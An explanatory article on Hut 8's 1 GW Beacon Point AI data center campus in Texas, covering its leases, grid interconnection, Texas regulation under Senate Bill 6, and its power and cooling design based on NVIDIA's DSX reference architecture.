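# Hut 8's Beacon Point AI data center campus in Nueces County, Texas: engineering, power and partners

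## What Beacon Point is and how its size is measured

Beacon Point is an AI data center campus in Nueces County, on the Gulf coast of Texas. Hut 8, a Miami company listed on the Nasdaq and Toronto exchanges, is building it on land that it first meant to use for bitcoin mining. The campus has two phases of equal size, and one unnamed tenant has leased both. AEP Texas, the American Electric Power subsidiary that owns the power lines serving the site, has agreed to supply the campus with up to 1,000 megawatts (MW). Hut 8 expects grid power to reach the site in early 2027 and the tenant to receive its first computing space in the third quarter of that year.

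Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes Hut 8 as a cryptocurrency miner that is moving into AI data centers. Most of its revenue still comes from computing services, a segment that includes bitcoin-mining chips and cloud computing. That segment brought in about $72.5 million of the company's $74.9 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hut 8's *Power-first execution model compounds* (2026), its results release of 4 August. Digital infrastructure, the segment that includes its data center leases, brought in $1.3 million.

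Hut 8 is the developer and landlord of Beacon Point. Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease on 6 May and said the tenant would install its own computing equipment for training AI models and for inference (running finished models to answer requests). The company supplies the buildings, substation, electrical systems and cooling. It calls each phase an "AI factory", a term the chipmaker NVIDIA also uses. Both phases are to follow NVIDIA's DSX reference architecture, a published design for gigawatt-scale AI data centers.

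The site is in the Calallen area, according to *Beacon Point AI*, a report for the Corpus Christi television station KRIS 6 (Hofmann, 2026). Hut 8's project page, *Beacon Point*, gives its area as 525 acres, or about 0.8 square miles, while the company's bond announcement of 9 June gives about 521 acres (Hut 8, 2026). Hut 8 has not explained the difference, which is too small to affect the engineering. On the project page, the company also estimates a capital investment of about $8.5 billion for each phase, with about 945 construction jobs and 115 permanent ones. The $8.5 billion covers "data center and compute infrastructure", and the page does not give a separate figure for the buildings. The June bond sale raised $4.25 billion for the Phase 1 data center, the substation, reserves and fees.

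Hut 8 describes the tenant as a "high-investment-grade company" and, Bloomberg Law reported, declined to name it. In its June bond announcement, Hut 8 defined the phrase as a credit rating of AA− or higher. AA− is the fourth-highest grade on the scale that S&P and Fitch use. The rating matters to bondholders because the tenant's rent repays them. In July, Hut 8 (2026) said that the same company had also leased the second phase. The project page still describes the campus as "multi-tenant", although one customer now holds all the computing capacity on offer.

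Nearly everything in the public record about the campus comes from Hut 8. The Corpus Christi Regional Economic Development Corporation, a local body that supports the project, posted a notice two days after the first lease, but the text is Hut 8's (2026) own list of headline points. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on the second lease, adds one sentence of description and attaches the press release but not the lease. A company faces legal consequences for misleading investors, so the signed leases, the interconnection agreement and the bond sale are fairly safe to treat as facts. The forecasts need more caution. Hut 8 labels its statements about construction, energization, delivery, expected capacity and contract value "forward-looking", the securities-law term for management's expectations about the future, and its May release lists delays,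 cost overruns, supply chain trouble and permitting among the risks to those expectations.

### Utility capacity and IT capacity

Megawatts measure the rate at which electrical energy flows. Data center developers measure this rate at two points, and the same project can look much larger or smaller depending on which they use.

Utility capacity is the most power that a site may draw from the grid. For Beacon Point, this is 1,000 MW, as set in the interconnection agreement, the contract under which AEP Texas connects the campus to the grid. IT capacity is the power available to the computing equipment. It is lower than utility capacity because transformers and backup systems lose some electricity as heat, pumps and fans use some to cool the chips, and lighting, controls and offices use a little more. The designers also hold some capacity in reserve.

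In May, Hut 8 said that the first phase would offer 352 MW of IT capacity, "requiring approximately 500 MW of utility capacity". The second phase has the same two figures. Together, the phases have 704 MW of IT capacity and about 1,000 MW of utility capacity, which is the 1 GW in "1 GW campus". Hut 8 has assigned all of the utility capacity to the two leases, so the 296 MW difference is not available for a third phase.

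The natural comparison for Beacon Point is River Bend, Hut 8's other AI campus, in Louisiana. Hut 8 announced a lease there in December 2025 and is building the campus with some of the same partners. The utility figures below come from the company's August results and the IT figures from its July announcement. The last two columns are calculated by dividing these figures.

| Project | Utility capacity | IT capacity | Utility ÷ IT | IT as share of utility |
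|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point, each phase | about 500 MW | 352 MW | 1.42 | 70% |
| Beacon Point, both phases | 1,000 MW | 704 MW | 1.42 | 70% |
| River Bend | 330 MW | 245 MW | 1.35 | 74% |
| Both campuses | 1,330 MW | 949 MW | 1.40 | 71% |

Hut 8 has allotted somewhat more grid capacity for each megawatt of computing at Beacon Point than at River Bend. At River Bend's ratio, a 352 MW phase would need about 474 MW, which is 26 MW less than Hut 8 has allotted. Neither lease announcement explains the gap. A different cooling design or a larger reserve could account for it. The 500 MW figure may also simply be half of a 1,000 MW agreement rather than a precise estimate of what the equipment will draw. Hut 8's wording is consistent with that possibility, since in May it wrote of a lease "requiring" approximately 500 MW and in July of a facility "supported by" 500 MW.

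Hut 8 often switches between IT capacity and utility capacity, which can mislead a quick reader. In the August results, chief executive Asher Genoot said the two campuses would put "nearly a gigawatt of contracted IT capacity" into service. He was referring to 949 MW of computing across two states, whereas the "1 GW Beacon Point campus" is measured by utility capacity at one site. On 1 December, Hut 8 announced a lease for a further data center at an undisclosed location. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* reported its size as about 200 MW of utility capacity. River Bend is 330 MW on that measure, so comparing the new project with River Bend's 245 MW of IT capacity understates the difference in size.

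### Why 1.42 is not an efficiency score

Readers who know data centers may take the 1.42 for a power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the industry's usual measure of how much electricity a facility spends on things other than computing:

PUE = total energy the facility uses ÷ energy the computing equipment uses

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all of a facility's electricity reached the computers. At 1.5, the facility uses another half unit on cooling, losses and everything else for each unit the computers use. PUE is based on the energy a facility actually consumes over a period, normally a year, so it averages cool nights with hot afternoons. Beacon Point's 1.42 is instead a ratio of two limits. The grid connection has to be large enough for the hour of the year when the south Texas summer puts the most load on the cooling system, with a margin for faults, maintenance and error in the design estimates.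 Most of the time, the campus should draw less than the limit.

If one phase ran its computers at the full 352 MW all year with an illustrative PUE of 1.2, it would draw about 422 MW on average, some 78 MW below its 500 MW share of the grid connection. For the annual PUE to reach 1.42, the phase would have to draw 500 MW in every hour of the year. With the computers at full load, 1.42 is therefore an upper limit on the PUE and a poor estimate of its actual value. At part load, the PUE tends to rise because some of the overhead continues even when computers are idle, so it could exceed 1.42.

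Hut 8 gave no PUE for Beacon Point in either lease announcement. It claimed a PUE of 1.06 for Vega, a site for bitcoin-mining chips with 205 MW of "nameplate capacity". That figure shouldn't be applied to Beacon Point, where it would imply that a phase draws only about 373 MW at full computing load. Bitcoin miners can usually switch off when power is short or a component fails, and they generally build with less backup than a tenant training AI models would accept.

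If the campus drew 1,000 MW continuously from the Texas grid, it would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year (1,000 MW for 8,760 hours), the most the agreement would allow. Actual use will depend on how heavily the tenant uses its machines and on the campus's power usage effectiveness (PUE), and neither is public.

### The first lease and the schedule

The Phase 1 lease runs for 15 years and is worth $9.8 billion, with rent rising 3% a year. It is a triple-net lease, so the tenant pays the property's operating costs on top of the rent. If the $9.8 billion is all rent and the increases come once a year, rent is about $527 million in the first year and $797 million in the fifteenth. The tenant may renew three times for five years each. If the 3% increases continue through all three renewals, the 30-year total is about $25.1 billion, which matches Hut 8's published figure.

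The main dates are as follows.

| Date | Event | When Hut 8 gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Phase 1 lease announced | Past event |
| 20 July 2026 | Phase 2 lease announced | Past event |
| Q1 2027 | Initial energization expected | May, July and August 2026 |
| Q3 2027 | First Phase 1 data hall expected | May and August 2026 |
| Q2 2028 | First Phase 2 data hall expected | July 2026 |

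Hut 8's August results repeated the two 2027 dates and reported that construction of Phase 1 and the substation had begun. They did not repeat the 2028 date, so that date rests on the July announcement. On 2 September, S&P Global (2026) still gave the third quarter of 2027 as the target for the first Beacon Point hall, but did not claim to have checked it on the ground. In the summary line of its 4 November results, Hut 8 (2026) wrote that it was moving its contracted projects "toward delivery" but gave no dates.

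Energization, the first milestone in the table that is still ahead, is when the site's electrical equipment first receives power from the grid. Crews then have to test the electrical and cooling systems before any computing can begin. Based on Hut 8's dates, the first data hall could come about three to nine months after energization.

The "first" data hall in the table could mean all of Phase 1 or only part of it. In May, Hut 8 used "data hall" for the entire 352 MW facility, which would mean all of Phase 1 is due to be ready in the third quarter of 2027. In its bond announcement a month later, Hut 8 described Phase 1 as six data halls with a combined 352 MW, or about 59 MW each if they are equal in size. The June description is probably the better guide because it is more specific and Hut 8 wrote it to explain what the bond money would build. If so, the tenant will receive roughly a sixth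 of Phase 1 at first and the rest later. Hut 8 gave no date for the sixth hall in either lease announcement.

Stock analysts seem to expect a gradual start too. According to S&P Global, they forecast that Hut 8's digital infrastructure revenue, which includes River Bend, will rise from $5 million in 2026 to $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is well below the average of $1.75 billion a year that Hut 8 expects its two campuses to earn over their leases, partly because rents start low and Beacon Point's second phase would be open for only some of that year.

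## How the site got its power, 2025 to early 2026

Hut 8 first announced Beacon Point on 26 August 2025 as "Project 2", the largest of four planned new sites, with 1,000 MW of utility capacity in Texas (Hut 8, 2025). It would connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. Hut 8 did not name the county, utility or customer. In November, *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* still listed the site as undisclosed (Harper, 2025).

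Project 2 is almost certainly Beacon Point. It was the only 1,000 MW project on the August list. When Hut 8 announced the first lease in May 2026, it moved half of Beacon Point's 1,000 MW out of the pipeline category that Project 2 had entered nine months earlier.

Hut 8 first planned the site for American Bitcoin, a company it launched in 2025 to take over most of its bitcoin mining (running specialized computers that earn bitcoin by helping to secure its network). American Bitcoin trades on the stock market under its own name, but Hut 8 (2025) still described it as a majority-owned subsidiary in its third-quarter results. In the May lease announcement, Hut 8 wrote that it had originally underwritten the site "on a speed-to-power thesis" to serve American Bitcoin. This means Hut 8 judged the project worth the risk because it expected an early grid connection to be valuable and American Bitcoin's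 business to bring in enough income.

The company chose mining partly because it doubted that AI customers would come. On the August 2026 results call, chief executive Asher Genoot said that at the time of the first investment, "we weren't sure the location hit the requirements of AI workloads" (Hut 8, 2026). The doubt was reasonable. *Data Center Growth in Texas* (Lin, Arzumanyan and colleagues) explains that data centers that answer users' requests in real time benefit from being near those users, while centers that train models can sit in remote places with plenty of cheap power. According to Genoot, AI demand then grew so fast that customers began to treat location as a preference rather than a requirement.

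Hut 8 did not date the switch in its May announcement. The switch came before the redesign of the first building, which Genoot said happened in the last few months before the lease. No bitcoin mine ever operated at Beacon Point. Genoot has stressed that the company's first two AI campuses are greenfield projects, not converted mining sites.

### The power-first model

Hut 8 calls its approach "power-first". The company looks for land where it can get a large grid connection, and secures both before deciding what to build and for whom. Genoot contrasts this with developers who start with a building and then look for electricity. On the August call, he listed the tests a project has to pass: the amount of power and how soon it can be available, the certainty of the connection, control of the land, a path to permits, access to data networks, customer demand, the capital needed and the expected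 return.

Hut 8 sorts its projects into stages. The table shows the utility capacity at each stage, in megawatts, when Project 2 became public and when Hut 8 announced the first Beacon Point lease.

| Stage | What Hut 8 has done by then | 25 August 2025 | 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence | Identified a site and begun checking power, fiber and viability with utilities and landowners | 6,815 MW | 5,315 MW |
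| Exclusivity | Secured a clear path to ownership, through exclusive rights or an interconnection agreement that the utility has offered | 1,255 MW | 1,680 MW |
| Development | Signed definitive land or power agreements, or both, and begun design work and talks with customers | 1,530 MW | 550 MW |
| Construction | Signed a customer and started building | Not yet a category | 830 MW |
| Total | | 9,600 MW | 8,375 MW |

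The August 2025 total excludes 1,020 MW that Hut 8 counted as already commercialized. The May 2026 total is the "8.4 gigawatt development pipeline" that the company quotes to investors, and it is a loose measure of what Hut 8 can build. About 63% of that total was in diligence, where Hut 8 is still finding out whether a site has usable power. Only 1,380 MW had reached development or construction, including 1,000 MW at Beacon Point and 330 MW at River Bend.

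Project 2 moved from exclusivity to development in August 2025, which by Hut 8's definition means the company had signed "definitive land and/or power agreements" by then. The "and/or" leaves open whether Hut 8 already had its contract with the utility or only the land. In May 2026, Hut 8 reported that the interconnection agreement had been signed but did not say when.

### Who delivers the power and who sells it

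AEP Texas will deliver electricity to the campus but will not sell it. In the parts of Texas with retail competition, including the Corpus Christi area, state law separates the business of owning power lines from that of selling electricity.

ERCOT operates the grid. It matches generation to demand from moment to moment, runs the wholesale market and orders utilities to cut demand when supply runs short. It owns no lines or power plants. Its grid serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand and is separate from the other US grids, according to Lin and colleagues. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) regulates the utilities and oversees ERCOT.

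The energy comes from generators, which sell it through a retail electric provider. A large customer can buy at wholesale prices that change through the day, fix a price for years ahead, or have its retailer arrange a contract with a particular wind farm or gas plant. Hut 8 did not name a retailer or generator for Beacon Point when it announced the first lease. The tenant probably pays for the energy, because the lease makes it responsible for operating costs. Genoot also told investors in May that Hut 8's AI leases do not expose the company to swings in power prices.

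The agreement with AEP Texas gives the campus the right to draw up to 1,000 MW, but it does not buy any electricity or reserve a power plant. Some other US markets pay generators to keep capacity ready for future years. ERCOT has an energy-only market, in which generators earn most of their money from the electricity they deliver and rely on high prices during scarcity to justify new plants. Lin and colleagues see this as a challenge for long-term reliability as data centers grow, and add that the state's transmission lines have struggled to keep up with demand, particularly in North and West Texas.

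### How a large customer connects

The customer first sends a request to the transmission utility, which for Beacon Point is AEP Texas, stating how much power it wants, where, and on what schedule. A big data center usually asks for its power in steps over several years because it cannot use all of it when the first building opens.

The utility then studies how the new load would affect the grid, and ERCOT reviews the results. Engineers first model power flow through the surrounding lines and transformers, both in normal conditions and with a major line or power plant out of service. If any equipment would overload, the utility needs to upgrade it or limit the new load until it can. A short-circuit study checks that circuit breakers can interrupt the high current that a fault would cause. Stability studies cover the seconds after a disturbance. For a data center, one concern is that a brief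 dip in voltage could make the whole site switch to backup power at once, suddenly leaving the grid with hundreds of megawatts of excess generation.

If the studies show that the grid can take the load, the utility and the customer sign an interconnection agreement. It typically sets the maximum demand, the equipment each side will build, the security the customer must post and the dates. Who ultimately pays for wider grid upgrades is a separate dispute in Texas.

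The utility then builds or extends high-voltage lines to the site, where a substation steps the voltage down to a level the campus can distribute. Hut 8 is paying for the substation at Beacon Point. The utility and the customer test the protective equipment and meters before the utility energizes the site. Demand then rises as the tenant fills its data halls.

Hut 8 describes Beacon Point as past the agreement stage and under construction. According to its *Data Centers* page, the company has secured "key interconnection and site approvals" for 1,000 MW. Bloomberg Law also described the site as approved for as much as 1 GW. The "key" approvals may not be all the site needs, and neither description identifies who granted them.

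In its May announcement, Hut 8 also did not say which substation connects the campus to the grid, what voltage the lines are or which upgrades AEP Texas has to complete. Without these details, it is hard to judge how likely grid construction is to delay energization beyond the early 2027 date. A site next to a strong existing substation may need little more than a short line, while one that depends on a new long-distance line could wait years for its full supply.

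### The 1,000 MW will arrive in stages

The campus will get its power in stages. In May, an analyst asked when the second half of the campus would have power. Genoot replied that 700 MW would be available in the first quarter and the other 300 MW in "the 24 months thereafter", according to Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He did not specify the year, but Hut 8 expects initial energization in the first quarter of 2027, so the last of the 300 MW would arrive by about the first quarter of 2029.

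This ramp more than covers Phase 1, which needs about 500 MW, and leaves 200 MW for Phase 2 until more arrives. If Phase 2 has six equal data halls, as Hut 8 has described for Phase 1, each would need about 83 MW of utility capacity. The first 200 MW would then cover two halls, including the first, due in the second quarter of 2028. The later halls will depend on when in the 24 months AEP Texas delivers the rest. Genoot gave the schedule in a single remark on a call, before Hut 8 had leased the second phase, and gave no intermediate dates.

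Genoot also didn't say whether the 700 MW is firm. Power is firm when the utility has planned its network to deliver it at all times, except during a grid emergency or an equipment failure. A non-firm connection lets a customer start sooner if it agrees to cut its demand when nearby lines are full. The difference would matter little to a bitcoin miner but much more to a company with a building full of expensive AI chips. An AA− rated tenant and the buyers of $4.25 billion in bonds presumably checked this closely, which is some evidence, though not proof, that most of the Phase 1 supply is firm.

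Hut 8 did not say in May whether AEP Texas and ERCOT had studied the site as a bitcoin mine, an AI campus or both. Stability studies depend on how a load behaves as well as on its size, and a mine that shuts down when power prices rise behaves differently from a data center meant to run all day. If they first studied the site as a mine, the switch to AI may have required new studies.

### Senate Bill 6

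Texas changed its rules for large electricity customers while Hut 8 was developing the site. The legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, in response to a surge in power requests from data centers, many of them speculative. A developer could ask several utilities to supply the same project but build it only once, so planners could not tell real demand from duplicates.

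The Act covers new loads of 75 MW or more unless the PUC sets a lower threshold. It requires the commission to write standards for connecting them. Under these standards, a customer must disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer must also show that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and make a financial commitment, for example by posting security for each megawatt it requests. These requirements make speculative requests more expensive. The study fee is trivial for a project of Beacon Point's size, so the main constraints are the security and the proof of site control.

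The Act also requires customers to tell the utility about backup generators on their site. When the grid is short of power, ERCOT can have the utility direct them to run those generators or reduce their demand. Large loads that connect after 31 December 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during firm load shed, when ERCOT orders blackouts as a last resort to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The Act separately directs ERCOT to buy voluntary demand reductions from large customers ahead of an expected emergency.

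The Act left much of the detail to the PUC, which took more than a year to settle the connection standards and adopted them on 18 September 2026. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission had dropped a non-refundable interconnection fee from its March proposal and given projects more time to reach their energization milestones. The $100,000 study fee is in the statute, so the dropped fee must have been a different charge.

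ERCOT has meanwhile been moving to studying requests together in batches, to work out how much power the grid can give each project. Under the older approach, a utility studied each large load more or less separately. That works when requests are rare, but when dozens of projects compete for the same spare capacity, a study can be out of date before the utility finishes it because another customer has signed. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported in August that power companies had endorsed the batch framework. By then a state audit of data center requests had already delayed the first round, "Batch Zero", according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026).

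Of these rules, the emergency cut-off requirement most clearly applies to Beacon Point, which is more than 13 times the size threshold and will connect in 2027 if Hut 8 keeps to its schedule. It is less clear whether the September standards apply, because Hut 8 had signed its agreement with AEP Texas at least four months before the PUC adopted them.

An analyst raised this on the August call, asking Genoot how far Beacon Point was "grandfathered", or exempt from the governor's new demands because it predated them. Genoot did not say yes or no, but said Hut 8 felt "very confident in the package we put forward during the batch process". The reply suggests that at least some of the company's Texas capacity was going through the batch study, which could mean all of Beacon Point, only the 300 MW due later, or another project. If the whole 1,000 MW had been safely outside the process, Genoot could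 easily have said yes, and investors would have welcomed it.

Senate Bill 6 also sets rules for data centers that connect beside an existing power plant, but these do not seem to affect Beacon Point, because Hut 8 describes its supply there as a grid connection through AEP Texas. In July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that it quickly cut its demand in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The order may become a template for similar projects, but it does not set terms for a campus with an ordinary grid connection.

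### How much choice the model preserves

Hut 8 presents Beacon Point as proof that starting with power keeps a developer's options open. Genoot argues that with American Bitcoin as a fallback customer, the company could spend money on the site before knowing whether an AI tenant would want it. Hut 8 would earn more from an AI tenant, but it would build a mine if none came. He told investors in May that this spared the company from taking "speculative risk".

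The site's change of use to AI was valuable, even though the annual return appears lower than on Hut 8's bitcoin leases. Genoot said that Hut 8 looks for a yield of about 20% to 25% of construction cost on its leases to American Bitcoin. Hut 8 expects an average of $655 million a year from the first Beacon Point lease, or roughly 15% of the $4.25 billion it raised for Phase 1. But the bitcoin leases run for five years and depend on a volatile business. The AI lease runs for 15 years and its tenant has a very high credit rating, which is why Hut 8 could borrow so much against it.

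The early stages of such a bet are also fairly cheap. Genoot said Hut 8 had put in only 2.5% of the total investment at River Bend before it signed the lease. The company raised $3.25 billion for that project, about 95% of its cost, which implies a total cost of about $3.4 billion, with about $86 million at risk before the lease. A developer can afford to lose that much on a few sites if another becomes a project like Beacon Point. Hut 8 gave no comparable figure for Beacon Point.

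The fallback looks weaker than Genoot made it sound. Hut 8 controls American Bitcoin, so American Bitcoin was not an outside customer prepared to commit to the site. It also probably could not have used the whole site. Hut 8 was already running roughly 700 MW for the company in 2026, and Beacon Point would have more than doubled that. On the same call where he praised the fallback, Genoot said that American Bitcoin was "not looking to scale super aggressively" and had plenty of capacity. A mine on part of the campus is plausible, but a 1,000 MW mine is hard to imagine, at least by May 2026.

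One success is also little evidence of how often the approach fails, and Hut 8 publishes no list of abandoned sites. The four projects it announced in August 2025 are a small sample. River Bend and Project 2 found AI tenants, but the status of a 180 MW project in Texas is unclear. By May 2026, Hut 8 had 550 MW in development, of which Beacon Point accounted for 500 MW. The remaining 50 MW is too little to include the 180 MW site and matches the fourth project, in Illinois. The Texas site was not in construction either, because River Bend and Beacon Point made up all 830 MW at that stage. Hut 8 may have dropped the site, shrunk it, moved it back a stage or put it to some other use. The company's May update did not explain what happened to it.

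Earlier records are no clearer. In its results for 2024, Hut 8 reported three AI projects that would add over 430 MW "if secured". One became River Bend, but the others are difficult to trace because the company gives most early projects no public name. The pipeline totals do not give a failure rate either. Hut 8 (2025) reported a pipeline of about 10,800 MW at the end of June 2025, some 2,400 MW more than in May 2026. Failed sites could account for part of the drop, but the May figure also excludes 1,000 MW of possible expansion at River Bend, and new sites will have replaced some that left.

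A developer with a grid connection can keep its choice of customers only if the county lets it build for them, and that approval can be harder to get than power. On the August call, Genoot brought up a site in Logan County, Illinois, where Hut 8 had been going through the local approval process, and said community support was "paramount" before the company committed more resources to a project.

Switching a site from bitcoin mining to AI costs more once the miner has moved in. On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 announced a lease of about 200 MW of energized capacity to an AI developer. According to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), the same filing covers new terms with American Bitcoin, including notice to remove about 200 MW and payments of $25 million upfront, $25 million for removal and up to about $410.7 million in monthly installments over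 three years. The matching sizes suggest that American Bitcoin is making way for the new tenant, although Hut 8 has not named the site. If so, the change could cost up to $461 million, or about 14 months of the $400 million a year that Hut 8 expects from the lease. At Beacon Point, Hut 8 changed its plans before any machines were installed, and it mentioned no payment to American Bitcoin when it announced the first lease.

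## The redesign from 224 to 352 MW, to May 2026

Before signing the first lease, Hut 8 raised the planned IT capacity of Beacon Point's Phase 1 building from 224 MW to 352 MW. According to its May announcement, after turning the site over to AI, the company had first planned the building, which it calls the first data hall, around the chips then in commercial use. NVIDIA was meanwhile preparing to release DSX, which has much more power in each rack of computers. Hut 8 redesigned the building around DSX and called the result a 57% increase "within the same land and utility footprint".

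The 57% increase is correct, since 352 ÷ 224 is 1.57, but it is less clear how the same footprint can support it. Denser racks fit more computing on the same floor, but they also need more electricity, which a better building design cannot supply.

### What DSX specifies

DSX is a family of designs and software that NVIDIA introduced in late 2025 for sites from 100 MW to several gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA had validated the design at a research center in Manassas, Virginia, and that it was the basis for the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. By March 2026, two months before the Beacon Point lease, NVIDIA had a DSX design for Vera Rubin, its new generation of AI hardware, according to I-Connect007.

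NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* is the fullest public description of the design, based on version 2.0 of the design guide, dated 19 August 2026. Hut 8 had signed both leases by then, so its engineers must have started from an earlier version. The overview is a good guide to the kind of building Hut 8 is planning, but some details may differ.

NVIDIA's building design uses repeating blocks. The smallest is a "scalable unit", which pairs an enclosed aisle of racks of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) with an aisle of supporting equipment. A data hall holds 18 of these units, or 24 in a version with closer power management. The Core, an area for networking, storage and shared services, is between the halls. The fiber links that join the halls into a single computing cluster can be at most 500 meters long, which limits how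 far the building can spread.

The design power of each GPU rack ranges from 198 kilowatts (kW) for MGX Gen 1.1, a version of NVIDIA's modular rack, to 330 kW for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs. Air alone can't remove that much heat from a single rack, so pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. NVIDIA designs for liquid at 45°C (113°F), which is warm enough for outdoor air to cool it without chillers for more of the year. The electricity saved can go to computing. NVIDIA also specifies a flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute for each kilowatt, or 495 liters a minute for a 330 kW rack. At that flow, if the coolant behaves like water, it leaves the rack about 10°C warmer than it entered.

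The rest of DSX is mostly software for planning and running the site. Two of the programs, MaxLPS and Flex, affect how a campus uses its power. MaxLPS combines warm-liquid cooling with power management so that an operator can install more GPUs than the site could run at full power, and run them at an efficient setting. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA DSX gives infrastructure builders a full-stack platform for AI factories* reported NVIDIA's figure of up to 40% more GPUs on the same power budget. Flex responds to grid signals, such as a high price or an order to cut demand, by slowing or moving AI work and drawing on batteries or on-site generation.

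| Part of DSX | Purpose | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities reference design | Building layout, power and cooling for MGX Gen 1.1 and Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | Version 2.0 dated August; full documents on a partner portal |
| MaxLPS | More GPUs within a fixed power budget | Included in the August design |
| Flex | Adjusting demand to suit the grid | Described in the August design; needs planning for each site |
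| Exchange | Sharing data between building controls and computer systems | Integration guide available |
| Sim | Modeling the site before and during operation | Design blueprint, sample files and network simulator available |
| DSX OS | Managing computers and scheduling their work | Announced by mid-2026 as open-source software |
| 800-volt direct current | Carrying more power to each rack | Equipment for mixed systems due in the second half of 2026 |

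Hut 8 can design the building to suit these programs, but its tenant will decide whether to use them, because the tenant will control the work that Flex would slow down or MaxLPS would manage. Neither of Hut 8's lease announcements mentions either program. Jacobs, the engineering firm managing the project, plans to use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the site, but has not said whether the model will use NVIDIA's Sim software.

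### From the substation to the chip

Hut 8 did not describe Beacon Point's internal wiring when it announced the leases. In NVIDIA's pattern, electricity reaches the chips in six steps.

1. Transformers at the substation lower the voltage of the incoming power. NVIDIA allows for any transmission line above 100 kilovolts (kV) and uses 230 kV in its glossary. The transformers bring this down to 34.5 kV.
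2. The main switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers and conductors, divides the power between the GPUs and the Core. NVIDIA uses four sets, of which three can carry the load if the fourth fails.
3. Cables take the 34.5 kV supply around the site in loops. Each loop normally draws power from one end, so if a section fails, operators can isolate it and feed the rest from the other end.
4. Transformers near the halls lower the voltage to 480 volts. Others supply the chillers at 4,160 volts.
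5. Power shelves in each rack turn alternating current (AC), in which the flow reverses many times a second, into the direct current (DC) that computers need. On current racks, this is at about 54 volts. Each group of four shelves can lose one and still carry the full load.
6. Small converters on the circuit boards lower the voltage again, to around one volt at the chip.

Beacon Point will need more switching equipment than a typical DSX site half its size. NVIDIA specifies 34.5 kV switchgear that can carry 2,500 amperes. Three-phase power is the square root of three times voltage times current, so one main conductor can carry at most about 149 MW. A 500 MW project phase would need at least four, plus any spares.

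Higher power causes the most trouble in the last stretch, inside the rack. Current is power divided by voltage, so a 330 kW rack needs about 6,100 amperes at 54 volts but about 413 at 800 volts. The lower current allows thinner copper conductors and wastes less energy as heat. NVIDIA's *Data Center/Cloud Solutions* contrasts the present chain of AC conversions with a future one in which equipment converts AC to 800-volt DC once and sends it straight to the racks. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, also sees 800-volt DC becoming more common, for the same reasons.

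It is less clear how far DSX had moved to 800 volts by the time Hut 8 redesigned its building. In March, Hitachi presented its 800-volt system as fully integrated into the Vera Rubin design and aimed it at "future NVIDIA rack designs". NVIDIA's *800 VDC Architecture* described 800-volt power as a future update, with a choice of converting at the rack, at the end of a row or for a whole hall. The August overview still shows 480-volt AC serving the buildings.

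These accounts are compatible if 800 volts is an option for later racks and AC is the starting point. In August 2026, NVIDIA set out a path from AC sites through mixed systems to buildings designed for 800 volts throughout (Tarre, 2026, *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*). The mixed stage depends on a new power rack that converts AC to 800-volt DC near the computers. According to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, this rack was due in the second half of 2026, and more than 80 manufacturers were building products to the new specification.

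Phase 1 will therefore probably open with AC distribution, perhaps with 800-volt equipment in some rows. Hut 8 had bought equipment with long delivery times by July, before NVIDIA set out its plan. Phase 2 is due about nine months after Phase 1, which leaves more time for changes, but Hut 8 did not mention 800-volt power for either phase in its announcements.

### Backup power

A conventional data center has batteries that keep its computers running for a few minutes during an outage, until diesel generators take over. NVIDIA's design protects the Core this way, but not the GPUs. The batteries of its uninterruptible power supply (UPS) cover the Core's network racks and some cooling equipment. Standby generators, two more than the load requires, then take over to keep critical networking and cooling available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

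The GPU racks have no UPS, so a grid failure could stop them at once. The pumps and chillers would stop too, and the cold water already in the pipes would absorb heat until the generators started and the cooling system restarted. An outage like this is expensive but tolerable for a company training a model, which can resume from its last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. The Beacon Point tenant plans to do both training and inference, and an outage is worse for inference because users are waiting for answers.

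NVIDIA also allows for a large battery system on the 34.5 kV network. It could smooth out the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes, keep the site running through brief faults, or supply power when the grid is short of it. NVIDIA leaves each project to decide whether to install a battery and how large it should be.

Hailey Miller, Hut 8's senior director of regulatory and government affairs, told KRIS 6 News that "we also have backup generation on site" at Beacon Point. She was explaining that homes and hospitals would get power before the campus in an emergency. She did not say how many generators there would be, what fuel they would burn or whether they would support the GPUs.

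Backing up only the Core and its cooling would take far fewer generators than backing up the whole site. In NVIDIA's example of a site with about 250 MW of IT capacity, the Core and its cooling use 22.8 MW. At 352 MW of IT capacity, they would use about 32 MW, which 11 diesel generators of 3 MW each could supply, or 13 with two spares. Backing up a full 500 MW phase would take about 167 generators before spares. Generators for the GPU cooling system would add to the lower figure for a DSX-style site. Hut 8 has not given a number, so "backup generation" could mean anything from about a dozen generators to more than 160.

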